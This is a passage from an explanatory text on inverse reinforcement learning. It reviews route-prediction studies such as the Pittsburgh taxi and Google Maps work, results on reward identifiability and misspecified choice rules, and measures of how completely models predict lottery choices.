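The Pittsburgh taxi study was the first large test of these methods. Ziebart and colleagues divided 12 weeks of GPS records, covering more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They fitted their models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and end points of the trip. The map had more than 300,000 road segments. The researchers described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and estimated one reward function for all 25 drivers.

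| Method | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn rule, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL beat the fastest-route rule by 6 points on distance matched and by 10 points on trips matched almost completely. That is a good result for a reward function with so few weights, but the predicted route still differed substantially from the real one on 47% of trips.

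The comparison with the fastest route probably overstates how much the model learned about preferences. The researchers estimated travel times from each road's speed category, without traffic data. If taxi drivers avoided a type of road because it was slower than its category suggested, the fitted weights would wrongly indicate that they disliked the road itself. The test also doesn't measure how well the model predicts other drivers' choices, because the same 25 people supplied the trips for both fitting and testing.

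*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by the same team, added the time of day, reports of accidents and congestion, and a separate adjustable cost for every road segment. It also used 80% of the trips for fitting instead of 20%. The model then matched 82.6% of distance and almost completely matched 61.0% of trips, compared with 72.5% and 44.0% for the fastest route. The study changed the features and the amount of training data together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

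The study also compared IRL with Markov models, which predict a driver's next turn from what drivers did at that intersection before. The best Markov model predicted 86.2% of turns correctly, against 93.2% for IRL. The gap was much larger on whole routes. The Markov model predicted nearly the whole route for only about 30% of trips, far fewer than the fastest-route rule did. Copying past turns works at a familiar intersection, but predicting a full route to a new destination requires many correct turns in a row, often at intersections with few relevant records.

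No shared reward function could have predicted every trip, because people disagree about the best route. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, including rush hour, midnight and fresh snow. No route was the favourite of more than 8 students in any situation, and only 6 students kept to one route across all six. A model that takes account of the time and the weather can predict some of this variation, but the differences between people remain.

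### The Google Maps study

In the Google Maps study mentioned earlier, Barnes and colleagues fitted rewards to 110 million trips. They modelled a road network of about 200 million states and tested the rewards on 10 million trips from different dates. They divided the world into regions and fitted a separate set of rewards for each. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

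Learning a reward instead of a policy made the system practical because the same road rewards work for every destination, whereas a policy must specify a turn at each junction for each destination. Google could calculate each road's reward in advance, store it and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route whenever someone asked for directions.

The main measure was the share of trips on which the model's best route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of trips, a version with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8%, and the IRL model matched 49.6%. The 16–24% improvement that Google reported is relative, as Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*. For driving, it is less than 7 percentage points. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers such as mopeds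 and scooters, for which the detailed results cover only nine test cities. In those cities, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

So the model still missed about half of all driving trips, although the test was strict. An average drive had about 100 road segments, and a difference in even one counted as a miss. A more forgiving measure divides the number of segments that the predicted and actual routes share by the number that appear in either. By this measure, the overlap rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

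It is harder to tell how much of the agreement reflects preferences. The trips came from people using Google Maps navigation, and many of them were presumably following the route it suggested. Their records would look like a preference for that route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, even after they removed noisy and poor routes.

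Some of the improvement came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The most detailed model learned to give the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistaken penalty and restored the sensible route. That reward is useful for finding routes, but it would be misleading to read it as a preference for driving past the gate.

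A reward function learned in one of the five cities was also usually less accurate in another city than that city's own model. The largest drop, 9.1%, was between Barcelona and Syracuse, while a few pairings showed no drop. Drivers in these cities may have different preferences, or the same features may mean different things on different streets.

### Better routes with worse probabilities

Before training the worldwide model, Barnes and colleagues compared many combinations of fitting method and reward function in the nine test cities. The fitting method made only a modest difference. With linear rewards, the maximum-margin method matched 42.4% of driving trips exactly, while Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL both matched 45.2%.

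The researchers also developed a method that lies between these. It considers every possible route for the first several turns and assumes the best route after that. It matched 45.5% of trips and, with a limit of ten turns, trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, in detail nearby and roughly further ahead. The faster training is useful, but a gain of 0.3 points is weak evidence about human planning.

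Changing the reward function mattered more. The results for driving with Bayesian IRL were:

| Reward function | Parameters in the worldwide version | Exact matches | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.2% | 3.6 |
| Separate value for each road | 360 million | 49.0% | 26.8 |
| Neural network plus value for each road | about 360 million | 49.9% | 3.0 |

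Negative log-likelihood is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Giving each road its own value raised accuracy by almost 4 points but worsened this score from 3.9 to 26.8. If the scores are averages per trip, as their size suggests, 3.9 corresponds to giving the traveller's actual route a probability of 2%, and 26.8 to a probability of less than one in 400 billion. The same jump appeared with maximum entropy IRL and with the researchers' own method.

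As with the 99/1 forecast for Ana and Ben, overconfidence worsens the likelihood without changing the accuracy. If we multiply the fitted weight for Ben's supermarket trips by ten, from −0.69 to −6.9, the model still predicts the main road and is still right 80% of the time. But it now gives the side streets a probability of about one in a million, and Ben takes them on one trip in five. The average negative log-likelihood rises from 0.5 to 2.8, entirely because of the trips on which the model is confident and wrong. In the Google results, a minority of such trips could account for most of the increase.

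Barnes and colleagues report these figures without explaining the jump. The overall scale of the rewards is a more likely cause than memorising individual roads. Memorising can't be the whole cause, because adding a neural network to the same kind of road-by-road values brought the score down to 3.0. The linear model and the neural network can stretch or shrink all the costs together, which has the same effect as fitting $\beta$. The road-by-road model seems to start from the hand-tuned costs and learn a correction for each road, so it can fix a mistake like the Nottingham gate but can't easily make every choice less certain. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but its results for two-wheelers fit it. Their trips were about a third as long, which leaves less distance for cost differences to build up, and the score rose less, from 3.6 to 9.0.

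Google needs only the best route, so it can tolerate poor probabilities. Accurate probabilities matter more to a city deciding whether a side street can handle occasional traffic, since an overconfident model would predict almost none. They also matter to a system that has to distinguish a driver's mistake from evidence that its model of the driver is wrong. The worldwide model, which combined a neural network with road-by-road values, scored 8.2, while the same design scored 2.9 in the nine test cities. The paper doesn't explain that difference either.

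### Later work on route choice

Transport researchers have used similar methods to predict routes for planning. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, studied taxi trips on a network of 712 road links in part of Shanghai. They used adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One generates routes, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones and supplies the estimated reward. This avoids the backward pass, which becomes slow when the reward depends on many details of each trip.

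The standard version of adversarial IRL often produced routes that went in circles and never reached the destination. Zhao and Liang fixed this by giving the networks information about the destination, including its distance and the number of turns on the shortest route there. This makes the reward better at guiding a simulated driver, but harder to interpret as a description of real drivers' preferences.

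The inverse reinforcement learning model predicted routes more accurately than the logit models that transport planners normally use. It was still more accurate when every destination in the test was new, even with only 100 training trips. On new destinations, behavioural cloning did much worse than inverse reinforcement learning after 100 or 1,000 training trips but about as well after 10,000, so learning a reward helped most when data were scarce.

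For their main scores, Zhao and Liang compared each predicted route with all the real routes in the test data between the same start and end points, and kept the best match. A prediction could therefore score well by resembling one driver's route even if most drivers went another way. One pair of places had 59 trips along 12 different routes. The model reproduced the spread of those trips well, which is a form of aggregate accuracy.

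*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews IRL and imitation learning for routes and daily activities. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) credits flexible learned models with better predictions. It cites Zhao and Liang's work as an example of IRL, and RoutesFormer, a 2024 model that learns from long sequences of turns, as evidence that learning from such sequences can improve accuracy. It notes that most learning-based methods still focus on the distribution of routes between two places, the choice of turns or a hidden reward function.

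## Why accurate prediction does not settle what people want

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so a model can predict well with a wrong reward, as Google's model did on the gated road in Nottingham.

Several rewards fit Ben's driving equally well, even if a researcher knows exactly how he turns rewards into choices. Watching him in new situations can rule some of them out. But if the researcher doesn't know how he turns rewards into choices, every possible reward fits, and no amount of watching him will narrow them down.

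### Different rewards with the same behaviour

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data could single it out. Perfectly rational behaviour reveals very little about rewards. If Ben always takes the back streets, his choice fits any reward that favours them, whether by a minute or an hour, as well as the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell noticed. Occasional mistakes make the reward easier to identify. Under Boltzmann rationality, Ben would take the motorway half the time if his reward were zero. If he takes it one morning in ten, the researcher can rule out that reward and, after fixing $\beta$, calculate how much higher his reward is for the back streets. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves perfectly consistent people out of its analysis for this reason.

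Some ambiguity remains however long the researcher watches. *Potential shaping* gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose Ben's drive on the back streets takes 10 minutes to the bakery and another 20 to work, so the rewards are −10 and −20. Giving the bakery a potential of 15 and everywhere else a potential of zero, with $\gamma$ at 1, changes the reward for the drive to the bakery to +5 and the reward for the drive from there to work to −35. The total is still −30, so Ben's choices don't change. But anyone who read the new numbers as his feelings would conclude that he enjoys the first part of the trip and hates the second.

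Different rewards for the possible outcomes of an action can also lead to the same choices, as long as their average is the same. If the motorway is jammed one morning in five, rewards of −20 for a clear motorway and −50 for a jammed one average −26. So do rewards of −10 and −90, or −26 for both. Ben chooses a road before he knows whether it is jammed, so we can't tell from his choices whether he loathes jams or doesn't mind them.

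Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these two ways or by a positive multiple. So if Ben is Boltzmann-rational and nothing else changes, the researcher will, with unlimited data, learn a reward that ranks every policy correctly.

The ranking can be wrong when something changes. Suppose, leaving the toll aside, that roadworks make the motorway jam on two mornings in five. With rewards of −20 and −50, the motorway's average falls to −32, so the back streets, at −30, become the better choice. If both outcomes are assigned −26, the motorway still looks better. Skalse and Abate show that no standard choice rule can guarantee the best policy after such a change, even if the rule is correct. This weakens the main argument for learning a reward instead of copying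 a policy. A researcher can still remove much of the ambiguity by assuming that only minutes and tolls matter, or by watching Ben on days when jams are more common.

### Three explanations of the same driver

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals when the choice rule is unknown. They call the choice rule a *planner*, $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. An explanation of Ben is any pair for which $p(R)$ equals his actual policy. They assume that the researcher already knows this policy completely and can predict what Ben would do in every situation. Suppose, to keep things simple, that he always takes the back streets. At least three explanations fit:

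| Ben is | What he wants | How he chooses | How to help him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | The back streets | Picks what he wants most | Leave him alone |
| Anti-rational | Anything but the back streets | Picks what he wants least | Send him down the motorway |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits | Nothing makes any difference |

In the rational explanation, whatever Ben does in each situation has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and he picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, so whatever he does has a reward of -1 and he picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the indifferent explanation, the reward is always zero and the planner returns Ben's policy whatever the reward is. Any other reward function paired with that planner would also fit his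 behavior.

Watching Ben in more situations can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict every choice he would ever make. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity about jams. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour under all possible transition probabilities removes the kind of ambiguity in the jam example.

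The potential loss is large. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is a worst case that treats every reward function as possible, including ones nobody would take seriously.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject an anti-rational Ben, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces Ben's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each explanation in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

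Suppose Ben wants to save money and sometimes misjudges the traffic. Reversing both his reward and his planner gives a model in which he wants to waste money but plans against that goal. This model predicts the same behaviour, and its program needs little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because anyone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single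 character. The mirror-image result seems the hardest to avoid, since it only requires that the language can reverse a sign with little code.

People often agree when they work out each other's goals. Mindermann and Armstrong answer this objection by arguing that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could derive them from behaviour alone. IRL could still work if researchers can find a few good assumptions and write them down. Asking Ben what he wants would still require these assumptions, because his answers are more behaviour to interpret, and people's accounts of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

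### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano isolated the same difficulty with a thought experiment that assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes the difficulties of collecting data and fitting models, and he considered it wide open.

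Christiano's main point is that predicting people more accurately doesn't help solve the problem. A machine that acts on a perfectly accurate model of Ben will miss the new tunnel, just as he does. To do better than Ben, it needs a model of which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. That model determines everything the machine does differently from him, but the usual test of predictive accuracy can't show whether it identifies the mistakes correctly. Christiano accepted that simple models of error work well enough for tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company.

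Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including imaginary ones. Most people would still say that he is addicted and would not want a machine to offer him cigarettes. They know this from experience of addiction, but standard IRL cannot learn it from Bob's choices, even with unlimited data.

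Steinhardt and Evans also describe a possible remedy, which is to predict what people would choose after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. Such choices may be closer to what people really want. This is a fairly plausible normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong have in mind. But most records of behaviour contain few such choices, and Steinhardt and Evans consider it hard to turn the idea into a safe and practical algorithm.

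### When the wrong goal predicts almost as well

Bob's case is extreme because the wrong explanation never makes a wrong prediction. More often, a wrong explanation makes a few wrong predictions, but too few to affect its accuracy much. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal can easily reduce its accuracy below 99%. A researcher who picks the more accurate model will then infer the wrong goal.

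Log-likelihood helps only a little. If the "enjoys dull tasks" model gives dull work a probability of 99% every day, it scores about −5.6 over the hundred days, and most of that loss comes from the last day. The model with the correct goal beats this score only if it gives the person's actual choices an average probability of almost 95%, which is a high standard for any model of human behaviour.

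Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that a model with the correct goal would also predict details the other model misses, such as which tasks the person does first. But they point to the history of language modelling, where linguists expected models that analysed a sentence's grammar to predict its next word better than models that used only the preceding words. The simpler models predicted better. Analysing grammar seems to have helped only in uncommon cases, which had little effect on the average score.

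A wrongly inferred goal becomes apparent when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the person's real goal appears on day 50, they will take it, while the model that assumes they love dull tasks predicts another 50 days of work. Testing the model on more days like the first 49 would never reveal the mistake.

Procrastination causes a different error. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. She loses 1 point for doing the work, gets an unknown reward for finishing it, and loses almost nothing by delaying. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

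Hyperbolic discounting can lead people to put off work until the last possible day. Suppose doing a task is worth -1 point to Alice and the reward, which arrives three days later, is worth 5. She divides each value by one plus the number of days until it happens. Working today is worth $-1+5/4=0.25$. Working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+5/5=0.5$, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every day until the last day, when she does the work because 0.25 is better than 0, the value of not working.

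Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the work off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to the work not being worth doing for her. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise, so nine days of data had barely changed it. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the work. It clearly did better, but the researchers knew which bias to include because they had built it into Alice themselves.

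### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about what someone knew or could have done. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Similarly, a system that assumes Ben knows about the tunnel has to conclude that he dislikes tunnels enough to waste 15 minutes every morning avoiding one, so it would have no reason to tell him about it.

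*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the errors a robot makes when it is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will wrongly infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Nothing in her choice reveals the error, because the packet she bought is on the robot's list of options. The error would have been obvious if she had picked something that wasn't on the list.

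The researchers simulated people choosing paths across four grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. They varied which paths the person considered and which ones the robot assumed the person had considered. For each type of mismatch, they ran 24 cases and measured how much worse the robot did than if it had known which paths the person considered. The median loss was zero for every type, because the mistake usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's best path.

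The averages differed much more. In the worst type, each list contained paths missing from the other, and only the robot's list contained the best path of all. The losses there could be ten times the largest loss in the two most similar types. If the person chose the best path on their list but it looked terrible next to the robot's other options, the robot could learn nearly the opposite of what the person wanted. Other mismatches did no harm on average. When the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the losses and gains cancel if both arrangements are equally likely.

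In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. A path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this path, so it learned a badly wrong reward and performed poorly. These were toy problems with simulated people, but a real person could easily overlook a path in the same way.

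### How much a slightly wrong choice rule matters

No choice rule describes people perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Researchers have proved that the error in the reward can be large under some assumptions but stays small under others.

Skalse and Abate (2023) consider a researcher with unlimited data who finds a reward that reproduces a person's behaviour exactly, but who assumes the wrong choice rule. They ask when this reward is still good enough. If the researcher needs only the best policy, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. If the researcher needs the correct ranking of all policies, the only harmless error is a wrong $\beta$, the parameter for how consistently the person chooses better actions. If the researcher assumes perfect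 rationality, no error is harmless. Under any of the standard choice rules, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a reward for which even the best policy is wrong.

These results count any difference as a failure, however small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the difference, using a distance between reward functions that limits the worst possible regret. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and usually about 0.5 if they are unrelated. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. An arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a distance close to 1. These results were worse than Skalse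 and Abate had expected, since they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher has a reward function that fits Ben's behaviour, and adds 990 points for arriving at the bakery and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth −990 on arrival and the two cancel, so the new function fits the data equally well. But if Ben's actual discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only −980, and a machine that used this function with the correct discount factor would give each visit to the bakery 10 extra points. If the added rewards were a thousand times larger, each visit would get 10,000 extra points, which would outweigh everything else.

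The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because the error in this example becomes large only if the method can add enormous rewards that cancel. A penalty on large weights, or a reward that depends only on a few sensible features, would exclude most such cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their results, though the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They also note that their definition is a worst case, since a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a choice rule to fail.

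Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious when two options are nearly equal. If Ben's two routes differ by a hundredth of a minute and $\beta$ is 1, he takes the better one 50.25% of the time. Reversing his preference would change this by only half a percentage point, so a tiny error in the data could reverse his inferred ranking. Taking the wrong route would lose him only a hundredth of a minute per trip. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it measures loss as a share of the most he could lose.

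Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a worst case. For any assumed choice rule and any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the rule predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They do this by giving the person a strange attraction to exactly the actions that appear in the data. They argue that real people are unlikely to be like this, which seems right.

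They then prove that under certain conditions the error in the reward can't be large if the error in the choice rule is small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights in the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred weights. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log-likelihood lost per choice when a researcher who knows the true reward predicts with the assumed rule $\tilde\pi$ instead of the person's real rule $\pi^*$. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

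The bound requires that only one set of weights fits the data best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

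Even when the condition holds, the bound can be weak. For a choice between two roads, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking one of them. It is 0.25 for someone equally likely to take either road, but only 0.001 for someone who takes the same road 99.9% of the time. With $c$ that small, the bound multiplies the divergence by 2,000. Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their limit is 400, which is too high to be reassuring.

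| | Skalse and Abate (2023) | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Unlimited | Unlimited | Average over possible datasets |
| Possible rewards | Almost any | Almost any | One set of weights fits best |
| Measure of error | Wrong best policy or ranking | Distance between rankings | Squared distance between weights |
| Guarantee covers | Every possible reward | Every possible reward | The true reward, on average |
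| Effect of small errors | Often breaks the guarantee | Can be very large | Limited, if log-concavity holds |

These results are compatible because the alarming ones concern the worst reward function, while the reassuring one concerns the average outcome under stricter conditions. Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' choices because several rewards nearly always fit equally well, and because two rewards can be close in squared distance yet rank policies in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

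Experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism for simple tasks. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. There was lava in between, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, while others cared too little about later rewards. In every layout, small errors in the assumed choice rule led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

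Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown part of the reward was the position of the pad. Ten people played, and many crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate the whole group, treated it as the true human policy, and moved the assumed choice rule towards it in steps. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed rule got closer to this policy.

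This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number to infer. The assumed rule also moved directly towards the right answer, whereas researchers trying to improve a model of real people don't know which direction is right. The researchers could calculate the divergence in their bound only because the game defined the true reward, and good predictions can't replace knowing that reward. If Ben were anti-rational and the researcher assumed he was rational, the fitted model could predict him perfectly even though the divergence at his true reward would be enormous.

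### Learning people's biases from data

If a model assumes the wrong rule for how a person chooses, more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors that come from estimating a policy and its values, but only if the person chooses according to a version of Boltzmann rationality. If they don't, the method still produces a specific reward, which may not be the person's own.

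Some researchers have therefore tried to learn the choice rule as well. Suppose a researcher asks Ben to drive to 20 addresses as fast as he can. The researcher knows Ben's goal on these trips, so if Ben avoids the motorway when it is faster, the researcher can treat that as a bias and allow for it when interpreting his commute. This works only if Ben tries to be fast and makes the same mistakes when he drives for himself.

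Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this kind of learning in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Mindermann and Armstrong, discussing an early version, write that the method could assume the person is close to Boltzmann-rational, then start from that rule and adjust it to fit the behaviour. It could also assume that the researcher can learn the planner from examples with known rewards. Either assumption would rule out an anti-rational Ben. Mindermann and Armstrong called the attempt promising, but Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

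*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to Mindermann and Armstrong and to Skalse and Abate. Because a wrong choice rule is dangerous and behaviour alone can't reveal the right one, it trains a model to infer reward directly from behaviour. The behaviour can be flawed in any way, and nobody has to describe the flaws in advance. But the training examples must be labelled with the correct reward, which is easy to obtain when the experimenter sets the task and much harder to obtain for what people want from their lives.

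*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the standard choice rule but limits how wrong it can be. It assumes that some reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour under that rule. A person with a different $\beta$ can meet this condition, since $\beta$ only rescales the reward. Under this assumption, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the person would, apart from ordinary estimation error. The assumption is reasonable for a skilled driver who makes small mistakes, but it fails for Bob, because the reward that best explains his smoking assigns value to cigarettes.

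## How well average choices are predicted

Models of human choice make their best predictions in laboratory experiments on lotteries. A participant might choose between $20 for certain (option A) and a 50% chance of $45 (option B). This choice is much easier to predict than Ben's drive to work, because the researcher knows every payoff and probability and knows that the participant saw both options.

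The models usually predict the share of participants who choose option A over option B. For example, A might pay $20 for certain and B might pay $45 half the time. B pays $22.50 on average, so people who cared only about their average winnings would all choose it. If 62% choose A instead, one explanation is that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. If the value of a sum is its square root, A is worth 4.47 and B is worth half of 6.71, or 3.35. The Boltzmann rule with a $\beta$ of 0.44 then predicts that 62% will choose A.

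The standard score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares. A model that misses every share by 10 percentage points has an error of 0.01.

### Completeness and the noise ceiling

No model can reliably reduce this error to zero, because the observed shares depend partly on chance. If 15 people each answer once and the wider population is evenly divided, the observed share will typically differ from 50% by about 13 percentage points. The lowest error any model could achieve with the same information is the *irreducible error*, and the corresponding accuracy is the noise ceiling.

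Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this idea into a score. *Completeness* compares how much a model improves on a naive guess with how much any model could improve on it:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

Suppose guessing 50% for every problem gives an error of 0.040, a model gives 0.012, and the irreducible error is 0.005. The model removes 0.028 of the 0.035 that any model could remove, so it is 80% complete.

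The irreducible error is hard to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues use a method called table lookup, which needs no theory of choice. They split the data into ten parts, compute the average answer to each problem across nine of them, and use those averages to predict the tenth. They repeat this with each part in turn. When many people have answered each problem, no model given only the problem can predict much better. When few people have, the averages are unreliable, and researchers have to substitute the most accurate flexible model they can train. A better model might exist, so this substitute can make completeness look too high.

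By this measure, cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, is 95% complete at predicting the sum of money people consider as good as a given lottery. Its mean squared error was 67.38, so it typically missed by about 8 units of currency, but no theory using the same information could have done much better. When people tried to produce random sequences in another task, the best model of their errors was only 24% complete.

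Completeness also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose Ana takes the motorway nine mornings in ten and Ben takes it one morning in ten. Without information about who is driving, the best possible forecast is 50%, with a squared error of 0.25 per trip. With that information, the lowest possible error falls to 0.09, and the 50% forecast captures none of that improvement. A model of lottery choices can therefore be almost 100% complete and still predict individuals poorly.

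A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore measures how restrictive a theory is as well as how complete it is. It fits prospect theory separately to three groups of people with different attitudes to risk, and finds it 98%, 88% and 92% complete relative to the best possible prediction for each group.

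*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the usual score uses whichever parameter values fit the data best. It proposes *probabilistic completeness*, which accounts for all the values a theory allows and the probability it assigns to each. A theory that predicted the right degree of loss aversion in advance would score higher than one that allowed any degree.

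### Ten thousand lottery problems

Influential papers on risky choice used only a few dozen problems, and the largest previous dataset had fewer than 300. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed choices on 9,831 problems in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). The problems came from choices13k, a larger collection in which each problem had at least 15 participants, who each answered it five times. The researchers paid each participant according to one randomly selected gamble.

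Instead of testing one formula at a time, they used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. Expected utility theory requires only that a gamble's value is the utility of each payoff multiplied by its probability, all added together:

$$V(A)=\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$$

A network learned the curve $u$ from the data, and the Boltzmann rule turned values into choice probabilities. Prospect theory adds a second curve, which converts the stated probabilities into the weights people seem to give them. A broader class of theories does not require multiplying payoffs by weights but still values each gamble separately. The most general network takes both gambles as input together and can produce almost any pattern of choices. If a broader class predicts new problems better than a narrower one, at least one of the narrower class's assumptions is probably wrong.

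The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. They also measured how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose:

| Model | What it can learn | Majority choice correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Utility and probability curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each curve, blended to suit the problem | 84.15% |
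| General network | Any effect of either gamble | 84.81% |

These are percentages of problems, so a model can get a problem right even if 45% of participants chose the other gamble. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble reduced mean squared error the most.

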